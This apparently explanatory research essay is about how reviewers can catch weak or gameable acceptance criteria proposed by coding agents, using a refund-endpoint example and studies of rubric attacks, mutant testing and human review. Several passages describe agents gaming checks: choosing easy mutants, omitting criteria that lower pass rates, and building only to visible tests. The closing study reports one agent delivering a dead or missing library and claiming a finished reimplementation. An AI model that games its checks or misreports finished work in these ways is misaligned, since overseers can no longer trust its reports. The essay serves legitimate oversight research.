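Adding a different kind of mutant made more difference than adding more of the same kind. Zhang and Zhai tested the specifications that rejected every rule-made mutant against the model-written ones, then did the reverse. In a typical condition, about a fifth of these specifications accepted at least one mutant of the other kind, and the average ranged from 7% to 31% across programming languages and inputs. A score can therefore be stable and still too high. Both kinds of mutant also left some faults untested, because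 Zhang and Zhai excluded certain functions whose behaviour the specification tools couldn't express. Some of these involved concurrency, which is the source of the fault in the refund that goes wrong when two requests arrive together.

### Attacking criteria written in prose

No verifier can check whether a report "explains the main risks". For criteria like this one, researchers use one model to write a poor answer and another to judge whether it meets the rubric.

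In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attacks on a rubric to repair it before anyone trains on it. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task. A separate model checks the answer against the criteria. If the answer passes them all, a judge decides whether it has a serious defect. If it does, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without a change. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks until the repair added a criterion for the location.

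Yang and colleagues then took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and checked whether each rubric gave it the higher score:

| How the model produced the rubric | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Wrote it directly | 70.1% |
| Looked for exploits without writing answers | 71.7% |
| Wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
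| Wrote answers that exploit the rubric | 77.1% |

Asking a model how someone might exploit its criteria therefore helped much less than making it write an answer that exploits them. However, the answers in these pairs weren't written to exploit a rubric, so the figures don't show how many attacks the repaired rubrics would withstand. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics and judged whether a defect was serious, so it was unlikely to add criteria for defects it didn't recognise.

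Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, measured how often attacks succeed against model-written rubrics that nobody has repaired. Their 169 tasks all demand a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. In one, the user wants a single definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials of preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on prevention for "0.0%" because there were no trials. An attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying the evidence gave no such probability scored 36. The rubric was incorrect as well as incomplete, because it penalised the honest answer in addition to rewarding the wrong one.

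Each task had a *certificate*, a document stating what an honest answer may and may not claim. The model writing the rubric saw the task and the evidence but not the certificate. An attack succeeded if it scored at least as high as the honest answer and a third model found that it made claims the certificate forbade. Across eleven models and 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%.

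Rubrics written from the certificates withstood every attack on those 45 tasks. This is unsurprising, because the same certificates defined a successful attack, but it shows that rubrics that withstood the attacks could be written for these tasks. Qin and colleagues also explicitly told the rubric writers to guard against such answers, but this didn't close the gap.

### Dropping criteria that every attempt meets

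When trainers score work by the fraction of criteria it meets, as Yang and colleagues do, easy criteria inflate the score of bad work. The fake refund from earlier meets A, B and C but fails D, so it scores three out of four. If the agent split criterion A into three, the same fake would score five out of six.

A *discrimination filter* tries to remove this padding without using mutants. A model makes a group of ordinary attempts at the task, a judge checks each attempt against each criterion, and the filter drops any criterion that nearly all the attempts meet. For reinforcement learning, such a criterion seems to be useless. If every attempt meets it, it adds the same amount $w$ to every reward, and the advantage of each attempt stays the same:

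$$\frac{(r_i + w) - (\text{mean}(r) + w)}{\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

The filter can drop basic safety requirements, because often nearly every attempt meets them. Suppose a model omits the ownership check in 2% of its refund endpoints. In a group of sixteen attempts, the chance that all of them include the check is $0.98^{16}$, or about 72%. The filter would then drop criterion F, and an endpoint that let strangers take refunds would lose no points. If omitting the check made the code shorter or faster, and the trainers rewarded that, further training could make the omission more common.

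Criterion F isn't vacuous, because the mutant that lets any user refund a payment fails it. The filter can't distinguish a criterion that excludes nothing from one that excludes something rare, because it uses only the model's usual behavior. A safer rule is to keep any criterion that at least one mutant fails while meeting all the other criteria. Yang and colleagues similarly ask for criteria that an answer can violate one at a time. But the safer rule's results still depend on which mutants are used. With the first five refund mutants, it would drop A and C, because none of the five returns the wrong status code or accepts a request without an amount.

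### Who writes the mutants

An agent that writes its own mutants can choose ones that its criteria already reject. For the original three refund criteria, it might offer endpoints that crash, return an error for valid requests, leave out the refund id, fail to update the status, or accept a request without an amount. A, B and C reject all five, so the agent could truthfully report a 100% rejection rate for the same criteria that scored 20% above.

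The overseer could have another model write the mutants and reward it for each one that the criteria accept, much as Code-A1 rewards a separate model for tests that the code fails. But because criteria are supposed to accept good solutions, the model could earn the same reward by submitting a good endpoint and calling it wrong. The overseer therefore needs a way to confirm that each mutant is wrong. Zhang and Zhai used the developers' tests for this, Yang and colleagues used a model judge, and Qin and colleagues used their certificates.

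The results can depend heavily on the setup of the model that compares the attacks with the certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only that setup, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores. The proportion of successful attacks was 33.3% with one setup, 75.6% with another and 66.7% with a third. The certificates could also be weak. An early one, about vitamin D and mortality, ruled out a confident "yes" but allowed a confident "no", although the evidence was insufficient for either.

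Suppose a developer has asked for a refund endpoint. The tester could report that an endpoint that returns 50 dollars for a payment of 50 euros would pass the proposed criteria, and ask the developer whether that is acceptable. A developer who would have overlooked the missing currency criterion can answer this immediately. This seems to be the best reason for using mutants at the proposal stage, because even one mutant that passes gives the developer something specific to decide, whether or not the rejection rate accurately measures the whole list.

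Someone still has to think of the mutants, and another model may miss the same faults as the agent. Records of past failures would help. A payments company that once refunded customers in the wrong currency can reuse that fault as a mutant for every later refund feature.

### When the proposer trains against the mutants

If overseers can measure rejection rates, they can also reward the agent for high ones. Suppose the agent would pass an easy, a medium and a full refund list with probability 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50, as in the earlier example, and that these lists reject 20%, 60% and 100% of the five mutants. The trainers add $\lambda R$ to the reward for passing, where $R$ is the rejection rate and $\lambda$ is a weight they choose. Ignoring the chance that the reviewer rejects the list, the full list earns $0.50 + \lambda$ and the medium one $0.75 + 0.6\lambda$, so once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.625,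 the full list earns the most and the easy list the least.

This gives the agent a reason to propose demanding criteria even if the reviewer is careless. But it works only for requirements that the mutants test. A criterion about currency would slightly lower the agent's chance of passing and leave $R$ at 100%, so the agent would get more reward by omitting it, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Huang and colleagues trained models directly on rejection rates, but did not train them to pass their own criteria. Their models write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Before training, another model proposes inputs for each program and wrong outputs for those inputs. If a program returns the largest number in a list and the input is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the wrong outputs might be 3, 14 (the sum) and 100. A specification that requires only a result at least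 as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

Half of the maximum reward of 1 comes from the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. The other half comes from earlier steps: 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 for code that compiles and 0.30 for code that passes the verifier. An empty specification could therefore earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues feared the model would end up writing empty specifications, so they gave obviously trivial ones a reward of zero.

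The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs on a collection of harder programs it hadn't trained on, up from 18.2% before the training. A model trained with an all-or-nothing reward for matching or exceeding the strength of a reference specification rejected 17.6%. An all-or-nothing reward stops increasing once a specification passes that comparison, whereas a reward based on the rejection rate increases with each additional wrong output the specification excludes. The same process produced the wrong outputs for training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what kinds of error to expect. But the trained model's specifications also matched or exceeded the strength of the reference 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.9%, and that check didn't use the wrong outputs.

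In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the verification step from a smaller model's training, so nothing limited the reward for rejecting wrong outputs. The model's rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, while the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell below the 1.7% measured before any of this training. It had learned to write specifications that excluded more wrong outputs, but the verifier could rarely prove that the correct program satisfied them. An agent with this incentive might propose refund criteria that reject every mutant and also every endpoint a competent engineer would write.

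Keeping some mutants secret makes it harder to train for the score alone. Misu and colleagues did something similar when they gave coding agents Spec-Harness scores as feedback, without changing the models. The agents saw scores from one set of test cases, and the researchers graded the finished specifications on another. With feedback, OpenAI's Codex wrote adequate specifications for 41% of the tasks in one collection, up from 25% without it. On the same collection, however, the share of Anthropic's Claude Code specifications that passed the verifier fell from 68% to 45%. All three agents wrote adequate specifications more often on both collections, but only three of the six improvements were statistically significant.

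The secret cases in that experiment came from the same process as the visible ones. Zhang and Zhai's results suggest that such cases may not be enough, because a specification that rejects every mutant of one kind can still accept mutants of another. For the refund endpoint, a different type of fault, such as the wrong currency or two simultaneous requests, would be a better secret case than another version of the double payment.

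### Testing criteria before there is a solution

All the experiments on formal specifications so far started with a correct program. Its outputs served as the right ones, and altering the program or those outputs produced wrong ones. At the proposal stage, there is no correct refund endpoint yet, and building one to test the criteria would mean doing the work first.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, test a specification before any code exists. A model drafts the specification along with about ten example inputs and their expected outputs. A program then checks that the specification allows each input and accepts its expected output. It also tries random values and small changes to the expected output to find any other output the specification would accept for the same input.

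One of their tasks is to decide whether a list of numbers was sorted and then rotated. A draft specification said that if the answer is "true", the list must have been sorted and rotated. The search found that this specification also allowed "false" for the list 1, 2, 3, although the right answer is "true". A program that always returned "false" would have met the specification.

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to specifications in two published collections, using examples that came with them. In one collection of 189 specifications, nine minutes of testing on a laptop revealed 13 problems, and comparing the specifications with model-written versions brought the total to 16. In the other, testing found problems in 18 of 161 tasks. Most were specifications that accepted wrong outputs. Small, mechanical tests can evidently find weak criteria that people have published as a standard.

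The method is worse at finding criteria that are too strict. A model judge missed errors in seven of the specifications generated by Feng and colleagues' own system. Testing with examples caught two. The other five were all too strict in some way, and testing missed them because the examples happened to meet their extra requirements. The search for other acceptable outputs also assumes that each input has exactly one right output. This is not true of many ordinary requests, since two good reports on the same subject can have almost no sentences in common.

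A refund endpoint falls in between. The refund id may differ every time, but the number of transfers, the amount, the currency and the recipient should not. A developer could give one example in which a customer paid 100 euros, the merchant requests a refund of 40 euros twice with the same key, and the customer receives 40 euros once. A program could then vary each part of that outcome, trying no transfer, two transfers, 40 dollars and a different recipient, and report which versions the criteria accept. If the developer wrote "40 euros" and not just "40", this would expose the missing currency criterion without anyone having to build an endpoint or think of that fault.

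## Whether reviewers notice what a proposal leaves out

Approving a list of criteria protects overseers only if they can tell what the list leaves out. People who trust approval expect a competent reviewer to notice that the refund criteria never require a payment, while those who think approval leads agents to game the proposal instead expect many reviewers to miss it. Invented approval rates, such as the careless reviewer who signs 95% of easy lists, can't settle the disagreement. Experiments on how people and models read incomplete lists and flawed plans provide better evidence, although each differs from reviewing acceptance criteria in an important way.

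### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a list with important items removed. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus a seventh for all other problems. They give the details in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

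Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All the students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays fell under each branch they saw. The instructions warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

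If people allowed fully for the missing branches, their estimate for "all other problems" would rise by the total that people who saw the full tree assigned to those branches. The researchers later repeated one of the comparisons with professional car mechanics. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Readers | Deleted branches | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as judged | Missing weight recovered |
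|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, given that students gave "other" 7.8% and mechanics gave it 6.0% when they saw the full tree. In the first row, for instance, "other" rose by 6.2 points when it should have risen by 39.

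Ignorance doesn't explain the second row. Students who saw the full tree rated the battery the most common cause, at 26.4%. The students who saw no battery branch came from the same population and presumably knew as much about flat batteries, but they gave most of that share to the branches they were shown. The estimate for the ignition system, for example, was 14.4% on the full tree and 34.3% on the shortened one. A developer reading the refund criteria could make the same mistake. They know that a refund has to move money, but the three lines about status codes and records may look like most of what a refund involves.

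Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics recovered 41% of the missing weight and students 16% on the same tree, though the difference is uncertain with so few mechanics. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely. An experienced payments engineer will therefore probably review refund criteria better than a newcomer but still underestimate what is missing.

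The original researchers replicated the effect in a second study. They also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged a failure to start, from any cause, to be less likely. If the same happens with acceptance criteria, a list with large gaps could make the task look safer and lead the reviewer to check it less carefully.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons for the effect, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Each suggests a different remedy for reviewers. If missing causes don't come to mind, the reviewer should think of requirements before seeing the agent's list. If readers assume a loosely named branch covers a missing cause, the criteria need more precise wording. Otherwise, a developer might take "a valid request returns status 200" to include sending the money. If readers assume that whoever made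 the list would have included anything important, it would help to remind them that the agent gains from leaving things out.

Participants in the experiments estimated frequencies, though, and nobody asked them to name a missing branch. A reviewer who looks for what is missing may do better than someone filling in percentages. But the instructions said that the list was probably incomplete, which is more warning than reviewers get from most proposals.

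### Reviewing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had people review an AI agent's plans. The agent, built on an early OpenAI model called GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a television repair, and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analyzed results from 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced unusually poor plans. About half of the 248 (121) could edit the plans, while the rest had to take them as written. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

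One flawed plan put two currency exchanges, buying 10,000 euros and then selling 5,000 dollars, into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained to participants, so it would skip one of the exchanges. Without edits, the plan never produced the right result. Yet among participants who couldn't edit it, 80% of those who would later supervise the agent's actions trusted it, as did 89% of those who wouldn't.

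Trust in the other two flawed plans was about as high, between 79% and 97% among people who couldn't edit them. But one of them produced the right outcome 78% of the time when the agent carried it out without supervision, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The currency plan is better evidence that people approve of plans that are bound to fail.

Only 17 of the 121 participants who could edit the plans (14%) left all six as the agent had written them. So most were reading the plans, but their edits didn't help much. On a five-point scale, average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to about 3.65. Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.35 and raised its rate of correct outcomes from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made all three correct plans worse on average. Being able to edit also didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad ones.

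The experiment shows that people can overlook the consequences of a badly organised plan, but it doesn't directly measure whether they overlook a missing requirement. The researchers had a separate grade for plans that failed to cover the task's requirements, and none of the six original plans received it. Participants used the button for deleting a step 394 times and the one for adding a step 183 times, but this doesn't establish that people seldom add what is missing. The count leaves out anything participants typed into an existing step, and deleting may have been the natural repair for some of the flaws.

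Unlike a typical developer, the participants could compare the plan with a full description of the task, which the editing screen showed above it. But they also had less at stake, because the money in the simulation wasn't theirs and each good plan or correct result earned them a bonus of five pence. A merchant reviewing refund criteria for a real shop would probably read more closely.

People's prior experience with language models barely correlated (0.05) with how well their trust matched the quality of the plans. Together with the fault-tree results, this suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of payments matters more than familiarity with coding agents. People who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, all of which would get worse if the agent sent forty lists a day. A current agent would make fewer clumsy errors than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but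 reviewers who seldom find faults have less reason to keep looking for them.

### Models that look for deleted lines

An overseer can hand the review to another model, which doesn't get tired. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find missing text under very favourable conditions. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). They then gave a model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines.

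The test had 4,302 cases, and 14 models took it. A model could find every missing line by copying out the whole original, so the researchers used a score called F1, which combines two rates. If $r$ is the share of missing lines that the model reports and $p$ is the share of its reported lines that really are missing,

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r} .$$

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning turned on, averaged 71.2%. It did well on numbers (95.4%) and poems (87.3%) but scored only 30.9% on pull requests, where no model got above 40.0%. Extended reasoning raised the scores of the two models tested with and without it by 7.9%, and used about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per case. Because the models produced so much text, the researchers thought they might be rebuilding the original document as they searched for the gaps.

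The researchers also ran the test in reverse on three of the models, inserting lines where they had previously deleted them. The models found nearly all the insertions in poems, and all three scored at least 86.2% on pull requests. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find, because the deleted lines were ordinary, while the inserted ones came from a Harry Potter dataset. A sentence about wizards is easy to spot in a program, even without the original to compare it with.

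Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text when processing later ones. Attention matches against items that are present, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, which showed that something belonged there without revealing what it was. Scores rose by 35.7% on average.

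Models did worse when fewer lines had been removed, perhaps because scattered single gaps are harder to follow than long ones. A reviewer model might similarly reject a proposal with most of its requirements missing but approve one that lacks only the transfer.

These models date from early 2025, so their scores don't show how well a current model would do. An agent that can run programs doesn't need to spot deletions itself, because a standard file-comparison tool lists every deleted line without error. The placeholder result is more useful here because it suggests how to present a proposal so that gaps are easier to see.

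### A deleted line and an unwritten requirement

A reviewer of acceptance criteria rarely has an original to compare them with. When the user has supplied written requirements, the review resembles AbsenceBench, but the criteria will be worded differently from the requirements. The requirement "Customers must not be paid twice" and the criterion "a repeated request leaves one ledger entry" share no words, so a file-comparison tool can't match them, and the reviewer has to judge whether the criterion ensures the requirement is met.

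When the user has typed one sentence, the reviewer has to supply the missing requirement from general knowledge. A model may be much better at this than its AbsenceBench score suggests. Nobody can infer a particular deleted line of a poem from the rest with much confidence, but many documents about payments discuss duplicate refunds, so a model that has learned from them can suggest a criterion for duplicate refunds without having seen a complete list of criteria. A model could also be worse at this than its score suggests, finding every deleted line in AbsenceBench but not thinking of duplicate refunds.

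Some requirements are known only to the user. Suppose the merchant wants a manager to approve refunds above 500 dollars. Nothing in the request, the code or general knowledge about payments would reveal this, so a reviewer model can learn of it only by asking the user. Li and colleagues used freelance tasks to show how much such questions can help.

Researchers could test whether a reviewer notices omissions by taking lists of criteria that experienced engineers consider complete for a given request and deleting one criterion from each. They would show the reviewer only the request and the shortened list. They would also need to include some untouched lists. A reviewer that suggests thirty additions to every proposal will usually name the deleted criterion, but an overseer who has to read them all will soon stop reading. The test should therefore measure how often the reviewer finds the deleted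 criterion for a given number of unnecessary suggestions.

Such a test could show whether people and models miss the same things. If developers tend to miss rare technical faults and models tend to miss what is specific to the business, having both review a proposal would catch more omissions than having either review it twice.

### Forms that ask for each item

Scientists face a similar problem when they write their own research plans. In a *preregistration*, researchers publish how they will collect and analyse their data before they see the results. This is supposed to stop them from trying several analyses and reporting whichever gives a striking result. But a vague plan still leaves them free to choose later, and an agent that drafts vague acceptance criteria keeps the same kind of freedom.

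Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared two preregistration formats on a public website. One gave researchers little guidance about what to include. The other had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and staff checked that the answers were complete but did not judge the quality of the research. Bakker and colleagues scored 53 plans in the free format and 52 in the structured one (a 53rd had been withdrawn) on 29 decisions that a scientist could otherwise make after seeing the data. A decision scored 0 if the plan left it completely open, 1 if the plan partly settled it, 2 if the plan fully settled it, and 3 if the plan also explicitly promised not to do anything else.

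The structured plans had a median score of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the free ones. If you picked one plan of each kind at random, the structured one would score higher about three times in four. Both medians are low on a scale that goes up to 3, although the top score was very hard to get.

The form made most difference where it asked a direct question. The table shows how often plans left a decision completely open.

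| Decision | Free format | Structured format | Did the form ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a positive result | 84.9% | 1.9% | Yes |
| How to treat missing data | 81.1% | 28.8% | Yes |
| What to do if the statistical model's assumptions fail | 96.2% | 84.6% | No |
| Which software and estimation method to use | 96.2% | 90.4% | No |

A structured form therefore depends heavily on whoever wrote the questions. If a payments company's form asks about currency, every agent that fills it in has to say something about it, but agents will probably leave out simultaneous requests if the form doesn't ask about them. The completed form may then make the reviewer more confident that nothing is missing.

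Asking also produced many weak answers. Nearly all the structured plans said something about what would count as a positive result, but 88.5% specified it only partly and 9.6% fully. For missing data, 63.5% did so partly and 5.8% fully. Language models can write a plausible sentence under any heading, so an agent might fill in "Permissions" with "the endpoint handles permissions appropriately". Even a vague answer helps the reviewer, who can object to it more easily than to an omission.

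Researchers chose their own format, so the comparison wasn't an experiment. Those who chose the structured format were competing for one of 1,000 prizes of $1,000. They may have been more committed to careful planning, or the check for completeness may have mattered more than the questions. The scorers could also see which format each plan used. But commitment alone doesn't easily explain the pattern in the table, since careful people would presumably have settled more of the decisions that the form didn't mention.

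Two trained readers independently counted the hypotheses in each preregistration, and their counts agreed in only 14% of cases. When they scored the preregistrations using a detailed protocol, they agreed 75% of the time. Two developers may well disagree in the same way about which requirements a list of acceptance criteria covers, unless they have a rule for deciding.

### Several proposals side by side

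*Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reviewing acceptance criteria proposed by AI models. A user enters a short description of a feature, and up to four models each propose criteria, which appear side by side. The user selects the criteria they want, edits them or asks for new ones, then submits a final list. The tool can also show the user the examples it gave the models for guidance. These examples come from a general collection and don't show what the user's own project requires.

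The tool records each selection and edit, so researchers can later study how people review. Abbasi and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the tool and don't claim that it produces more accurate criteria. They suggest that differences between the models' proposals can show where a request is ambiguous or where a reviewer should look more closely. They plan to study, among other questions, whether people revise criteria more when the models disagree.

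There is a simple argument for why disagreement should help. Suppose one model lists six genuine requirements of a refund endpoint and another lists five, with four in common. The second model found four of the first one's six, or two thirds. If it finds requirements independently of the first, it has probably found about two thirds of all of them, which puts the total at 7.5. In general, with lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ requirements and $m$ in common, the estimate is

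$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} .$$

The two lists together contain seven, so little seems to be missing. If they had only two in common, the estimate would be 15, of which the combined list would contain only nine. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.)

The method fails when the two models miss the same requirements. If both list the same six, the formula gives a total of six, whether or not they both missed others. Since models from different companies share many of their errors, the estimate will usually be too low. A requirement that appears in only one proposal is worth investigating, but agreement between the proposals is weak evidence that they are complete.

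Comparing proposals also gives the reviewer more to read. In an example from Abbasi and colleagues, the final list for a banking feature kept two similar criteria about updating an account balance, each from a different model. A tired reviewer might mistake a long list for a thorough one. Grouping similar criteria would help, as the researchers suggest, but they warn against merging them automatically because small differences in wording may matter.

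### A procedure for reviewing the refund criteria

A list is complete if every solution that meets it is good ($C \subseteq I$), which a reviewer can't check one criterion at a time. But suppose the task has requirements $1$ to $k$, and let $R_j$ be the set of solutions that satisfy requirement $j$. A good solution satisfies them all, so $I = R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_k$, and

$$C \subseteq I \quad \text{exactly when} \quad C \subseteq R_j \text{ for every } j .$$

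Reviewers can therefore check completeness one requirement at a time, by asking whether a solution could meet all the criteria and still violate that requirement. This takes a list of requirements that doesn't come from the proposal, so the procedure below starts with that list.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Write down your own requirements before reading the proposal | Reasoned from the fault-tree results, which didn't test it |
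| Match each requirement to a criterion | Indirect evidence from structured forms and marked gaps |
| Ask for the worst solution that would pass | Evidence from model-written rubrics, but not from lists of software criteria |
| Compare independent proposals | Reasoned only; Abbasi and colleagues have built a tool but not evaluated it |

Suppose the developer spends three minutes writing down requirements before opening the agent's three-line list: the customer gets the right amount back, nobody is paid twice, refunds never exceed the original payment, only the merchant who took the payment can refund it, and the merchant's records are accurate. This list is also incomplete, but because the developer wrote it before seeing the agent's, they had a chance to think of requirements the agent left out.

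They then match it to criteria A to C, which require a success code and a refund id, a payment marked "refunded" after a full refund, and an error when the amount is missing.

| Requirement | Closest criterion | How a solution could meet A to C and still violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the right amount | A | Return an id and send nothing |
| Nobody is paid twice | None | Pay again when the client retries |
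| Refunds never exceed the payment | None | Accept any amount |
| Only the right merchant can refund | None | Never check who is asking |
| Records are accurate | B | Ignore partial refunds |

The empty cells work like the placeholders in AbsenceBench because they mark where something should be. The first and last rows are easier to get wrong. A developer in a hurry could write "A" beside the first requirement, since a successful refund request sounds like a refund. The last column prevents this by making the developer look for a violation. It also makes it harder for an agent to gain approval with criteria that only sound related to the requirements.

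The agent's criterion C doesn't appear in the table because the developer hadn't thought about requests with a missing amount. Matching in both directions therefore improves the developer's list too, and shows that even a weak proposal from the agent is worth reading.

After adding criteria for the five requirements, the developer asks a model other than the agent to write the worst endpoint that would pass the new list. The model might write one that refunds the customer correctly but copies their full card number into a log file. Neither the developer nor the agent had mentioned card numbers, but the developer can see at once that this is unacceptable. Asking for the endpoint itself matters because, in Yang and colleagues' experiment, asking only how someone might exploit a rubric helped much less.

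Finally, the developer gives the original request and the same files to two models from different companies, neither of which has seen the list. Most of their proposals will already be on the list, so the developer only needs to read the differences. One of them might propose refusing a refund when the customer has already recovered the money through their bank. Granting that refund would be another way of paying someone twice, and a test that only repeats the refund request wouldn't reveal it. If the developer doesn't know how the company handles such cases, they need to ask someone before approving the list.

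All four steps would be too much work for a small change, such as the colour of a button. The first two take a few minutes and no extra software, so they seem reasonable for any task where a mistake would be serious. The other two are worth adding when the mistake would also be hard to undo, such as refunding the wrong customers. Someone who doesn't know enough about payments to write the first list can start with a form based on the company's past failures, or ask a colleague who does to write it.

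## Whether weak criteria are easier to catch before the work than after it

That procedure takes up a developer's time before any code exists. The developer could instead approve the list quickly and spend the time inspecting the finished endpoint. People who agree that approval moves the gaming to the proposal can still disagree about whether that is a better place for it.

### Two places to look

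A proposal is shorter than the finished work and easier to reject, but it has no behaviour to observe. A merchant reading the criteria may not think to mention that a manager must approve refunds above 500 dollars. If they try the finished page and see a junior clerk refund 900 dollars, they will probably object at once. Anthropic's engineer likewise had to try playing the retro game to find that it was broken. But trying the finished work doesn't expose every omission. For example, an endpoint that pays twice when two requests arrive together appears to work in a demonstration.

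Approving an incomplete list of criteria also makes it the standard for later steps, so a reviewer who misses an omission may make the next reviewer more likely to miss it too.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an omission takes five minutes to fix in the proposal, two hours after the work and twenty hours after release. With no proposal review, an inspection of the finished work catches 60% of omissions, so the average cost is

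$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 20 = 9.2 \text{ hours.}$$

Adding a proposal review that catches only 30% of omissions lowers the average to about 6.5 hours, so even a poor early review is worthwhile. But if the approved list makes the later inspector less alert, and they catch 40% of the remaining omissions instead of 60%, the average is 9.0 hours and most of the benefit is lost. If the inspector catches less than about 38%, the developer would have done better not to approve a list at all.

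A separate proposal stage may improve the criteria themselves. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined tests that coding agents included in proposed code changes. Strong checks of the program's output appeared in 18.2% of changes that added a feature and 24.9% of those whose main purpose was testing. *All Smoke, No Alarm* suggests making verification an explicit objective instead of bundling it with the feature. But the two kinds of change differ in other ways, and about three quarters of the testing changes still had no strong checks.

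### A perfect score for a missing library

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show in *Building to the Test* what can happen to a requirement that the checks leave out. They gave two commercial coding agents a working data table written in the web framework React and asked for an equivalent in Angular, another framework. Both agents were GitHub's Copilot tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The instructions explicitly asked for a library of reusable parts, not a single demonstration page.

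A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the researchers' 222 tests operated a demonstration page in a browser. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests but were told to treat them as an aid, not the goal. In the third, they could still run the tests, but the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance. Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but never its code. Each agent did three runs under each condition, 18 in total.

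Ma and colleagues also inspected four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation of the table. They looked for parts that were missing, or present but unused because the demonstration page implemented the behaviour itself.

| | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a dead or missing part |
|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with warning | 161 to 222 | 2 of 6 |
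| Access, without warning | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

GPT-5.5 never ran the tests in the run that scored 161. All eleven runs that used the tests scored 221 or 222, but seven of them left part of the library dead or missing. Five of those seven were GPT-5.5's and two were Claude's. In one run, GPT-5.5 produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet reported a finished reimplementation in its closing message.

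To confirm that a part was unused, the researchers replaced its code with code that did nothing and reran the tests. In one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to one of Claude's libraries, which the page did use, made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The agents had been told that the page must use the library, but none of the tests required it. Someone who compared the request with the tests before the work began could have noticed the gap. Afterwards, the same person would have seen a nearly perfect score, a confident message and, in most of these cases, a library that existed but did nothing. They could still have discovered the problem by trying to use the library in another program, a check that is possible only once the work is finished.

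Having the tests did help with the behaviour they covered. Without them, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours, which was obvious from the low scores. A less conspicuous difference was that every Claude run without access to the tests included the file needed to publish the library and at least ten tests of the agent's own, while none of the six runs with access included either, even where the library worked.

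The experiment covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. But the agents first saw the tests during the job, so the behaviour can occur without any training on them.

### Scoring an incomplete rubric more accurately

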